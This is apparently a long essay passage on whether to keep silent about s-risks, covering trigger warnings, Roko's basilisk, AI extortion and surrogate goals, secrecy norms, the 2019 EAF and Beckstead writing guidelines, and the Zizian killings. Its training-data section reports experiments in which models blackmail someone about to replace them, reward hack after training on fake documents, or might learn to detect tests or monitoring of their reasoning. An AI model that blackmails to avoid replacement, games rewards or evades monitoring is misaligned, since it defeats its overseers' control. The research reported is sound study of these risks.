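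Many people want warnings even if the warnings don't reduce distress. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) analysed 198 survey responses from students in Germany and found that 83% wanted warnings before upsetting material. While 71% expected warnings to make other people avoid the material, only 48% expected this of themselves. A short, factual warning may still be worth including as a courtesy, but an author who relies on it to protect vulnerable readers is probably mistaken.

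### Trying not to think about it

A common objection to telling people not to think about something, as Yudkowsky did in 2010, is that trying to suppress a thought makes it return more often. The idea comes from experiments in which people were asked not to think about a white bear for several minutes and were then allowed to think about anything. In what psychologists call a rebound, they often reported thinking about the bear more in the second period than people who had never tried to suppress the thought.

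The evidence for this rebound is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, an early meta-analysis, found a small to moderate effect. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reviewed this and two later meta-analyses. All three found a rebound on average, but 18% to 46% of the individual results, depending on the meta-analysis, were in the opposite direction. In one of the later two, *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. Once they corrected for this, the rebound was no longer statistically significant.

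Suppression may even help some people. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) worked with 120 adults from 16 countries who had each listed future events they feared and others they felt neutral about. Over three days of online training, 61 participants practised suppressing thoughts of feared events and 59 practised with neutral ones. They looked at a reminder of an event for four seconds while trying not to imagine the event, and did this 36 times for each event.

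Afterwards, participants remembered fewer details of the events they had suppressed than of those they had not, and imagined them less vividly. The effects were modest, with suppression accounting for about 7% of the relevant variation in recall and 5% in vividness (partial η² of 0.066 and 0.053). There was no sign of a general rebound. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid afterwards, and five found the fears they had not suppressed more vivid.

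Three months later, the suppressed fears were about as vivid as the others. They hadn't rebounded, though, and participants still reported less depression than before the training.

Pushing the thought away may not help an anxious reader. Niczyporuk reports that patients with OCD or post-traumatic stress disorder keep having intrusive thoughts even when they try to suppress them. In laboratory tests, suppression reduced memory in healthy people but had no significant effect in a combined group of people with mental health problems. Mamat and Anderson's most anxious participants did benefit, perhaps because they had structured training, which a warning on a forum doesn't provide. The LessWrong survey suggests that people with OCD are among those most likely to worry about the basilisk.

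The white bear experiments don't support an argument against bans, because they studied people trying to suppress a thought they already had, and a moderator who deletes a post is trying to keep other people from having the thought. A ban can still fail by attracting publicity, as the basilisk ban did, but that doesn't depend on whether suppressed thoughts rebound.

### Explanation and support

The RationalWiki editor started the article on the basilisk because answering emails from worried readers one at a time had become impractical. In 2014 the editor wrote that no more of these emails had arrived since the article was started. If the article was the reason, a public explanation had helped people whom LessWrong's silence had failed to help.

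Readers might also have stopped writing because they had found somewhere else to talk or had lost interest, and those who were still distressed after reading the article might have seen no point in writing to its author. The editor was also defending an article that LessWrong users disliked. Still, this is the only report here of what happened to frightened readers after someone changed how the basilisk was discussed, and it supports explanation over silence.

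Explaining a distressing argument to reassure people can also expose others to it. In the 2016 survey, 314 people (19.6%) said they had read Roko's argument on RationalWiki, almost as many as the 323 (20.2%) who named his original post. Some of the 314 would have come across the argument elsewhere, but others may have encountered it only because someone wrote the article to reassure people who already knew it. No one has measured whether the article relieved more distress than it caused.

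The balance between silence and explanation therefore depends on how many people have already heard the idea. If only its author knows a frightening argument, keeping quiet protects everyone else, but nobody else can point out a mistake in it. By 2016, about 81% of the survey's respondents had at least heard of the basilisk. Silence could not protect them from learning of it, and it kept the anxious ones from getting an answer. S-risks in general are in a similar position, because several organisations have published introductions to them. A plain explanation of this material that includes the objections and the low estimated probabilities, but leaves out vivid description, is probably kinder than silence.

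The Mental Elf takes a similar view of distressing material in general. Its contributors, who also work on guidelines to help young people talk safely online about self-harm, argue that how people share such material matters more than whether they add a warning, and that a warning can become a formality. They also recommend talking about online material offline and supporting people who have seen something harmful. A ban makes this kind of support harder to find, since the people most likely to understand a fear of the basilisk were on the forum where nobody could mention it.

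Some readers need more than a good explanation or a sympathetic friend. Niczyporuk suggests that people whose persistent thoughts disrupt their lives should work on them with a trained clinician. Clinical guidelines recommend exposure therapy, in which patients gradually confront what they fear, as a first-line treatment for both OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder. A reader who goes through refutations of the basilisk alone is not getting this treatment, and forum users can't provide it. But if forum users are free to discuss the subject, they can tell a frightened reader that the treatment exists.

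## The case for silence to avoid suggesting threats to AI systems or their users

An extorter can threaten to cause suffering and demand something from a victim who badly wants to prevent it. If the victim refuses, the extorter may carry out the threat so that the next victim takes future threats seriously.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think that strategic threats, made by powerful AI systems or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is an amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event can still account for much of it. An accident would produce one of the worst possible outcomes only by coincidence, whereas an extorter would deliberately threaten something the victim desperately wants to avoid. The researchers cite the Cold War as a case in which strategic threats endangered civilisation.

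*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposed a research programme on avoiding conflict between transformative AI systems, drawing on game theory, international relations and machine learning. Strategic threats are ordinary threats between parties who can communicate, so objections to acausal threats like Roko's basilisk don't rule them out.

### How publicity could invite a threat

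Public writing could give an extorter the idea of threatening to cause suffering, and it could also reveal that a particular person, organisation or AI system cares enough about distant suffering to make concessions to prevent it.

A simple model shows why revealing this might matter. Suppose an extorter demands something worth *D*, thinks the target will give in with probability *q*, and would lose *c* by carrying out the threat after a refusal. If the extorter always carries out its threats, making one is worthwhile when *qD* > (1 − *q*)*c*. With *D* = 100 and *c* = 20, *q* must be above one in six. An extorter that puts *q* at 10% expects to lose 8, so it makes no threat. If it reads the target's essays and raises its estimate to 25%, it expects to gain 10 and makes the threat. The extorter still expects the target to refuse three times out of four, and each refusal leads to the suffering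 the target wanted to prevent.

Publicity can also protect the target, because a public and believable commitment to refuse all threats lowers *q*.

An extorter acts on its beliefs about the target, and those beliefs may be wrong. Baumann makes this point in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which proposes a defence. Designers would give an AI system a *surrogate goal*, something the system cares about strongly and nobody else cares about at all. His example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter would then threaten to make the sphere, and if the system refused, the result would be a useless lump of platinum rather than a disaster. The system could still lose resources by giving in.

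A surrogate goal only works if extorters know about it and believe it is real. But once the system has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. Baumann suggests that it would be easier to announce the change before making it. A rule against publishing anything about threats would therefore hinder this defence.

The defence is far from complete. An extorter might threaten the original goal and the surrogate together to raise the stakes. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a surrogate goal would be unstable, since it might want another surrogate to protect the first. Baumann thinks designers could prevent this by making the AI value keeping its current goals. Researchers have since tried to get agents built on language models to react to a threat to burn money as they would to a threat against the person they act for. Further training, or extra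 software around the model, achieved this more precisely than written instructions did.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann published the first post about them the next year, and Yudkowsky independently proposed a similar idea. If two people can separately think of such an unusual defence, others can presumably think of the much simpler threats it guards against.

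### Does a superintelligence need hints?

A post on the EA Forum argues that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh the risk of giving a superintelligence ideas for threats.

The argument begins with what would persuade a victim. If someone told the American president that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings would suffer unless he complied, he would think the caller was mad and ignore the threat. A philosopher might take it seriously, but anyone willing to threaten simulated beings would also be willing to threaten the philosopher's family, job or reputation. Ordinary threats like these are easier to make and work on more people.

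In the model above, an ordinary threat usually has a higher *q* and a lower *c*. This seems right for human victims today, but it is less convincing for an AI system, which has no family and might control more resources than any person. If its designers had taught it to care about all suffering, including that of simulated beings, a threat of vast suffering might be the most effective one. Baumann worries similarly about a system that has learned human preferences, since an extorter might threaten to violate those preferences as effectively as possible.

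The author also thinks that a superintelligence would need no hints, because it will have read the whole internet and will know far more than anyone who worries about giving it ideas. The idea is also already familiar. People have threatened each other with eternal punishment for thousands of years, and drug cartels and authoritarian governments routinely threaten people's families.

An essay about threats could be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard for people and weaker AI systems, which will have access to powerful technology before any superintelligence exists. A superintelligence could probably work out for itself anything the essay could teach it about threats.

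The argument also leaves out what an extorter could learn about possible victims from public writing. Even a very intelligent extorter can't deduce from general principles which organisation would pay most to prevent distant suffering. But several organisations describe their priorities on their websites, so an extorter could easily look this up, and one more essay would add little to what it could find.

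Finally, the author argues that a small closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem. Fewer than 50 people worldwide work on s-risks, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. The author thinks they have not made great progress, and would not want to rely on the judgement of so few people even if they had.

This is a good reason to recruit more researchers, but recruiting them doesn't require publishing everything. Clifton's agenda discusses conflict between AI systems in general terms, and someone could read it and join the field without anyone having published a list of threats likely to work. The agenda also suggests that some of the people most worried about strategic threats see no need to keep the general logic of those threats secret.

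### The unilateralist's curse

A commenter replied that the post's arguments had merit but weren't new, and that there were plausible counterarguments. The commenter was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and recommended roughly the present level of caution, perhaps slightly more in some respects and slightly less in others.

Their main objection was to the decision to post at all. They thought it was unilateralist to argue in public, with an attention-grabbing framing, for a more casual attitude to a possible information hazard. In their view, the author should first have talked privately to people who were more worried and found out how widely opinions varied, since it is easy to publish later but hard to take something back. The author answered that they had already spoken to a number of people and had heard nothing that changed their mind.

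The commenter was referring to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an act to happen too often when any one of many people can do it on their own judgment. Suppose ten people have information that is dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The information gets out if even one of them makes that mistake, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 people, it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

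If the ten people voted and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would fall to about 0.015%. Both figures assume that the ten make mistakes independently. People who read the same forums and trust the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 10% with or without a vote.

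The same arithmetic counts against secrecy if any one person can block publication by calling something hazardous. If the information is worth publishing and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that somebody vetoes it. Deferring to the most worried person makes sense if wrongly publishing would be much worse than wrongly staying silent. That is probably true of instructions for making a weapon, but people disagree about whether it is true of general writing about threats.

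The commenter asked only for more consultation, not a veto. They also pointed out that public debate may be biased towards openness, because explaining why something is hazardous often means discussing the hazard. This is fair, but it also makes the case for caution hard to check. The commenter mentioned plausible counterarguments without giving any, and the author had to ask for them.

### Secrecy in biosecurity

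Biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent engineered pandemics and other biological disasters, faces a similar problem with more dangerous information. In an imaginary example of the unilateralist's curse from Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, one researcher publishes a report on how an attacker could harm a country, and another then publishes technical details, although both want to prevent harm. They also argue that a careless person may be able to use a dangerous idea that they would be unlikely to think of themselves. Security researchers may think of more of these ideas than anyone else because they are looking for them.

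Secrecy also has drawbacks. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes information hazards as a major obstacle to acquiring and evaluating knowledge in the field. In a dispute on the EA Forum, for example, one user argued that only AI could literally cause human extinction, and challenged others to describe a plausible way for a biological weapon to do it. Another user replied that describing one would be hazardous. The first user thought it was a bad sign if nobody could produce a single scenario, but readers could not tell whether people had no scenarios or were withholding them.

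Someone suggested sharing them privately. The first user calculated that if each of ten people had a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them would keep it was only 60%. The other user thought having nowhere to discuss such risks in detail would be stifling, and considered carefully managed private groups the best available compromise. But they agreed that experts could publish an overall probability of disaster while withholding hazardous details.

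That solution works less well for strategic threats. A biologist can withhold a laboratory procedure and still explain why engineered pandemics are dangerous. With threats, the general logic is the supposed hazard, so withholding it leaves outsiders with a number they can't check. Withholding it also achieves less, because the logic of a threat is far easier to rediscover than a laboratory procedure.

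People who favour disclosure sometimes point to computer security, where publishing a flaw lets the software's makers fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* accepts that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but warns against assuming the same about AI research. Whether disclosing possible threats would also favour defenders depends on whether there is a fix. Surrogate goals might become one, but they have too many unsolved problems to rely on yet.

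### Text about misbehaving AI as training data

Public writing might also affect how AI systems behave. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). If the text is full of AI systems that lie, seize power or threaten people, the model may learn to act that way when someone tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model can know about threats without being inclined to make them, so this worry applies even if a superintelligence would already know about threats.

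Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and film summaries. In one version's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

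The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions about situations involving deception, power-seeking and similar misbehaviour. Each question offered a good and a bad course of action. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the "article" questions, but the researchers had written no documents to match the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

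| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that what people already write about AI makes models behave worse, at least on tests like these. Adding more bad examples made a modest difference on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had a much larger effect.

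Some of the differences survived post-training. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. Unexpectedly, the model trained on bad examples throughout now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The harmful effect lasted in some other versions, which were given bad examples only late in training. The researchers trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options is a crude test of how a model would act.

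OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a follow-up with a more capable model, found a smaller effect. The model was about the same size as o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

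The expected differences still appeared on Tice and colleagues' questions, but they were smaller, and they mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. One conversation test is especially relevant to threats because it measured whether a model would blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The copy trained on good examples behaved better than the copy trained on bad ones, but both behaved substantially better than the copy trained on neither. Training on documents about misbehaving AI therefore seems to have made blackmail less likely in this test. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made questions of good and bad behaviour more salient to the model. They also warn that such training might only make models better at detecting tests.

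The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes an earlier experiment, from 2025, in which Anthropic researchers trained copies of the company's model Claude on fake documents about Claude itself. Some documents claimed that Claude constantly engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and others claimed that it never did. The copy trained on the claims that Claude cheated went on to cheat more, but every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly reduced the tendency.

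None of these experiments tested the effect of writing about s-risks alone or measured whether models threaten to cause vast suffering. The blackmail test comes closest, and it doesn't support the idea that describing bad behaviour teaches models to make threats. But the documents in that experiment described many kinds of misbehaviour, so we can't infer from the result how a large body of writing about threats would affect models.

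### Filtering instead of silence

The AI Futures Project has a stake in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI systems escaping human control. It argues that any single text is too small a part of the training data to matter much, and Tice and colleagues' results support this. Their experiment added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples during the main part of pretraining, plus a smaller amount later, and this raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. A 5,000-token essay would be a millionth of those 5 billion tokens. The project allows that a text might matter more if it described a particular model accurately enough for that model to recognise itself.

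If later experiments show a serious problem, the project wants AI companies to clean up their training data, since it would be impossible to get everyone to stop writing about misaligned AI. This looks like a better remedy than public silence, because a company can remove a document from its training data while leaving it online for researchers to read.

Filters are imprecise, however. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including material that had little to do with dangerous AI. In a later stage of training, it flagged a news report about a public discussion of military ethics, which mentioned a robot that finds land mines. The filter also removed any document that named certain AI safety organisations, such as MIRI, so it would presumably have removed much of the existing writing on s-risks. A filter aimed only at descriptions of threats would remove far less,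 but none of these experiments tested one.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, so removal may not be the best approach. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. A model trained without examples of such choices may not learn how to make them. Someone writing about threats could likewise describe how an AI system should refuse to make threats. Tice and colleagues still think that developers may need to filter out especially harmful material, such as details that would help a model detect when people are monitoring its reasoning.

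Filtering works only if a developer chooses to do it, and a model that can search the web may find the removed text later. It also doesn't stop a human extorter from reading the original. The argument for silence to prevent human misuse depends on the idea being obscure enough for silence to hide it.

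## The case for careful wording to prevent violence: the 2019 guidelines

Someone who believes that the future will be terrible might use violence to prevent it, without demanding anything as an extorter would. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote guidelines meant to make such violence less likely.

*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) is for people who write about s-risks or suffering-focused ethics. The "astronomical stakes" are the vast numbers of beings who may live in the future. The guidelines are mostly about wording, but they also include a request that writers reconsider publishing some texts. They were a precaution, since EAF knew of no specific case of the aggression it feared.

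### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Vollmer and colleagues thought that people who hold three particular beliefs at once are especially likely to do harm:

- *Negative future*: on its present course, human civilisation will probably produce more that is bad than good.
- *Naive consequentialist unilateralism*: people should always do whatever has the best expected results from their own point of view, even if it breaks common-sense moral rules and almost everyone else objects.
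- *Taking ideas seriously*: people should treat their explicit beliefs and goals literally, and look for creative and unconventional ways to act on them.

A pessimist who respects ordinary moral rules won't attack anyone, and a ruthless optimist has no reason to want humanity to die out. Someone who accepts the first two beliefs but treats philosophy as a pastime probably won't act on them. Even a person who holds all three may be harmless, because their other beliefs also affect what they do.

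Weakening any one of the beliefs would therefore reduce the danger. The foundation did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it considered a core part of effective altruism. It already argued against naive unilateralism but expected some people to adopt it anyway. It decided to advocate the negative view of the future less, while continuing to discourage unilateralism.

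As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people read a pessimistic essay and 20% of them come to expect a negative future. If 1% of readers are naive unilateralists, 30% take ideas seriously and the three beliefs are independent, six readers end up with the dangerous combination. A milder essay that persuades half as many people would reduce that number to three, as would halving the number of unilateralists. In reality the beliefs may go together, in which case more than six readers could be at risk.

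The two approaches have different drawbacks, though. Naive unilateralism is a bad way to make decisions whatever the future holds. But the negative view might be correct, and if it is, people making long-term plans need to know, and advocating it less could leave them worse informed.

Vollmer and colleagues thought the negative view of the long-term future was probably wrong as a forecast. They wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive, and that the best case for working on s-risks rests on strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it. If so, the restraint changes little of what researchers say, because few would have argued for the negative view anyway. But Vollmer and colleagues gave no evidence for their claim about what most of these researchers expect.

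### What the foundation asked writers to do

The guidelines covered all public communication, from social media and meetups to scholarly publications, and made four recommendations.

The most important aim of the guidelines was to minimise the chance that a reader would come away contemplating human extinction as something to bring about. Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to consider whether anyone could reach that conclusion from the text or from a garbled retelling of it. They considered a text especially risky if it praised efforts to increase the risk of extinction, drew attention to destroying the world as an option or suggested ways to do it. If such ideas were central to a text, they encouraged its author to reconsider publishing it. If a reader could merely infer them, they advised the author to look for ways to make that less likely.

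The 2019 guidelines generally preferred articles that described practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall. They argued that many articles already covered the theoretical questions, so a practical article would do about as much good as another theoretical one, with less risk.

The guidelines also suggested circulating some texts privately, as Google documents or PDFs sent to researchers, and said the foundation had raised awareness of s-risks this way. Private circulation keeps a text from most people who might misuse it, but also from strangers who could use or correct it.

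The foundation asked writers who still wanted to discuss fundamental questions to present their views in a more balanced way than academic convention requires. They were to include some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mention that these arguments are widely accepted among effective altruists. The foundation suggested citing, among other works, Beckstead's doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future and work on *moral uncertainty*, which concerns how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. It also provided a checklist, which included imagining their least sophisticated reader and considering asking for comments from people who disagreed with them.

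The third recommendation was to promote cooperation and compromise, for example through *moral trade*, in which people with different values make concessions that leave each of them better off by their own standards. Writers could also acknowledge other ways to improve the future, such as preventing extinction and promoting flourishing.

Finally, the foundation asked writers to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where they were essential to the point, and to add context when they did. It worried that such descriptions could lead to rash, emotional decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely the outcomes were. This is the same concern as Bostrom's evocation hazard. The advice seems the easiest in the document to accept, because following it doesn't weaken the argument.

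The foundation said it was not asking anyone to lie or distort their views. If a writer could not resolve a conflict between cooperation and honesty, honesty should take priority. This protects readers from false statements, but not from filtered evidence. A writer can say nothing about how bad the future could be overall, or send the strongest argument for pessimism only to friends, without telling a lie. Readers could then get a misleading picture from the articles as a whole, even if each one is accurate.

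The document was much stricter about violence than about wording. It prohibited "straightforward and severe violations of common sense ethics that involve violence", even when the person responsible claimed to be doing as much good as possible. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to charity clearly broke this rule. Stealing a laptop for the same purpose was wrong but did not break it, because it was not violent. People who committed or advocated such violence were not welcome in the community, and the foundation asked readers to report them.

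The foundation also wanted to hear about anyone who was seriously considering violence, although it did not propose to exclude people for discussing violence. Inviting such reports might do more to prevent violence than any change of wording, because it gives a worried friend somebody to tell before anything happens. But people who expect to be reported may stop talking to friends who could dissuade them. The foundation promised to respect the confidentiality of reasonable people who approached it in confidence.

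### The foundation's reasons

Vollmer and colleagues gave moral reasons for the guidelines as well as reasons of self-interest.

The 2019 guidelines aimed to prevent what other people would consider harm. Someone with the three beliefs might try to obstruct effective altruists who were working for the best possible future, so spreading the beliefs would be uncooperative. Common-sense morality also forbids violence and sabotage, which violate people's rights. For a more theoretical argument, the guidelines referred readers to Kantian ethics, the philosopher Derek Parfit and a form of the reasoning by which two copies of an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

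The 2019 guidelines also argue that violence would harm the cause of reducing suffering. An attempt to cause extinction, or to limit what civilisation could achieve, would very likely fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. Even after less extreme violence, other researchers would stop trusting people who worked on s-risks and might shut them out of work on AI alignment. The group would find it much harder to recruit staff and attract donors, and if it came to be despised, it could do no useful work.

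The strongest argument in the document is that an attack would make things worse. It relies on no moral premise that a violent pessimist would reject, and a reader could accept it while holding all three dangerous beliefs.

It also raises a difficulty for the first recommendation. Explaining in public why attempts to cause extinction would backfire requires mentioning the idea of causing it. Yet the explanation seems to be the kind of extra information that Bostrom recommends for some ideological hazards. It would help a pessimist who read the case for a negative future years ago, in a text no one can now withdraw.

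The remaining reason was that both sides could gain from working together. The foundation expected that better relations with other effective altruists would bring regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and more access to talented recruits and large donors. It thought many of the recommendations would be worth following even without these gains.

Someone could therefore doubt that any reader would turn violent and still follow the guidelines for the sake of trust. But this motive also applies to opinions that are merely unwelcome. An argument that extinction would not be so bad could drive away a collaborator even if it never moved anyone to violence. Vollmer and colleagues tried to separate the two concerns, and said they took no position on whether moral advocacy in general was uncooperative. A writer deciding what to leave out of an essay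 may find it hard to tell whether the worry is violence or lost trust.

### Beckstead's guidelines for writers on extinction

After the foundation began its own guidelines, Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). It was for organisations that write about existential risks and *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Beckstead wanted them to pay more attention to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views.

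His most relevant advice was to acknowledge that the future might go badly, and might contain a great deal of suffering, even if humanity survives. He listed several possible causes, including failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single world power with bad principles. He advised writers to avoid implying that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that a future without extinction would necessarily be close to ideal. He suggested they could also mention other ways to improve the future, such as preventing an AI arms race.

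He asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, compared with none existing, and that future lives will be good on average. These assumptions largely determine how bad extinction seems, and a reader who doesn't notice them may mistake a moral judgement for a fact.

Beckstead recommended that writers, where appropriate, bring up ideas for reducing astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment designed with that aim. He put this recommendation in bold because it was especially important to the foundation. It applied only if the writer was comfortable doing this, thought it could plausibly help, and followed the foundation's guidelines, and if the audience was receptive.

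The document also asked writers to mention ideas that discourage extremism, including moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse. Beckstead thus did not associate the danger of naive consequentialism only with pessimists. Someone who believes that extinction would destroy an immensely valuable future could also talk themselves into violence to prevent it.

The organisations that endorsed the document were:

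- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning
- MIRI
- Open Philanthropy

Bostrom, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman also endorsed it. Together, the endorsers greatly influenced what newcomers to the field read, so the document could have affected far more readers than the foundation's own writing did.

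Like the foundation, Beckstead thought truth should take priority over cooperation when the two conflicted. He listed four ways writers could go wrong by following his advice: treating an idea as more plausible than they think it is, discussing hypotheses they find too implausible to discuss, citing work that doesn't deserve it, and supporting proposals they find unpromising. All four would involve giving s-risks too much attention. He did not list the opposite mistake of leaving out an argument they take seriously.

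### The grant and the delayed publication

Both documents first circulated privately. Recipients had to ask the foundation before sharing its guidelines, and Beckstead wrote that his were not intended for publication.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The foundation writes the first version of its guidelines |
| 3 July 2019 | Beckstead makes the last update to his document |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy awards the foundation a grant of $1 million |
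| 10 September 2019 | The foundation finishes a revised version |
| December 2019 | The foundation publishes both documents |

According to Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), the grant was to support the foundation's research and general operations over two years. At $500,000 a year, it equalled about half of the foundation's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead investigated the grant with his colleague Claire Zabel, whom his guidelines named as a person to contact about anyone advocating violence.

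Open Philanthropy said it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt ambivalent about the foundation's work. It thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to emphasize more the goals that people with different values share.

The grant and the guidelines thus had closely related aims, and the same person worked on both. In December 2019 the foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned this grant as an example. That doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) asked the foundation about this in November, and it declined to answer.

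When the foundation published the documents, it admitted that it had not sought feedback as systematically as it should have, which had left some people in its network dissatisfied. It had planned only to describe the project in its end-of-year update, but now thought it should have taken the time to publish the full guidelines sooner.

Publishing the guidelines earlier would have served their purpose better. Nothing in them is dangerous to read, and a rule about public writing can only influence writers who know about it. Keeping the guidelines private also made them look more like a secret agreement than advice about preventing violence.

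### What became of the guidelines

The foundation promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then it had combined its s-risk work under the name Center on Long-Term Risk, whose *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* announced that an evaluation of the guidelines' effects would take place a few months late.

*CLR's Annual Report 2021* reported a further delay. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had not been able to give the project as many resources as it wanted, and planned a more thorough effort that year.

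The centre's next two annual reviews report no result of that effort and don't mention the guidelines, but the caution behind them continued. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) explained that the organisation was careful in how it communicated about s-risks and that this limited its outreach. Staff had spoken individually to more than 150 people who might contribute, of whom perhaps five to ten could become very valuable members of the community. They expected growth to stay slow without some kind of mass outreach among effective altruists.

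The 2021 and 2022 reports also said that making s-risks more salient could be harmful, and gave this as the reason much of the centre's research remained unpublished. This goes further than the 2019 document, which encouraged writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks. The reports don't say whether the harm would be violence, threats or something else.

Clifton, by then the centre's executive director, reported that most of its 2023 work on *commitment races* was not public. These are a cause of conflict between AI systems in which each side hurries to bind itself to a tough position before the other does. He made it a priority for 2024 to turn internal research into something the centre could share. Some of the unpublished work was therefore waiting to be written up, not deliberately kept secret.

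The foundation ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, last updated in October 2026. The centre has been an independent charity since the end of 2021. The page lists its constitution, budgets and funders, but no guidelines on communication. It is not known whether the centre still applies the 2019 guidelines, has replaced them or has let them lapse. The last commitment it announced ran to the end of 2022, and none of these reports includes the results of the reassessment it promised.

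### The Zizian group

The killings connected with the so-called Zizians are the most obvious test of the foundation's worry. This loose group formed around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. LaSota had spent time among the San Francisco Bay Area rationalists, the community around LessWrong and MIRI. Journalists have linked the Zizians to six deaths.

In November 2022 a landlord in Vallejo, California, was seriously wounded in a confrontation with tenants from the group, and shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two others over the attack on him. At the end of that year, the parents of another of LaSota's associates died in a shooting in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 the landlord was killed before he could testify, and prosecutors charged a man with the murder. Three days after the killing, a gunfight during a traffic stop in Vermont killed a Border Patrol agent and one of the two people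 in the car.

Federal prosecutors charged the surviving occupant with the agent's murder and announced in August 2025 that they would seek the death penalty. The defendant pleaded not guilty. Maryland police had arrested LaSota that February. The charges that followed included trespassing and weapons offences, but not murder. As of autumn 2025, no jury had reached a verdict on any of the killings.

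The connection with the basilisk comes from LaSota's blog posts, which journalists later quoted. In them, LaSota described coming to fear torture by hostile AIs as punishment for trying to save the world. The posts are good evidence that one person in the group took ideas like Roko's very seriously, but they are not evidence that those ideas caused a killing.

The group seems to fit two of the foundation's three beliefs. LaSota took unusual ideas literally and had little respect for conventional moral limits. The third, a negative view of the future, is harder to find in the alleged crimes. A dispute with a landlord and a gunfight at a traffic stop don't look like attempts to prevent a future full of suffering, and no prosecutor has presented them that way. Journalists have reported that members drew a different lesson from decision theory, never to yield to coercion and always to retaliate.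 If that idea contributed to the violence, gentler writing about s-risks would not have changed its influence.

The guidelines also probably came too late to help. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside an event run by the Center for Applied Rationality, and the foundation published its guidelines the following month. By then the group's members had long since read the material that interested them, and they distrusted the organisations that had endorsed Beckstead's document.

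### The Palm Springs bombing

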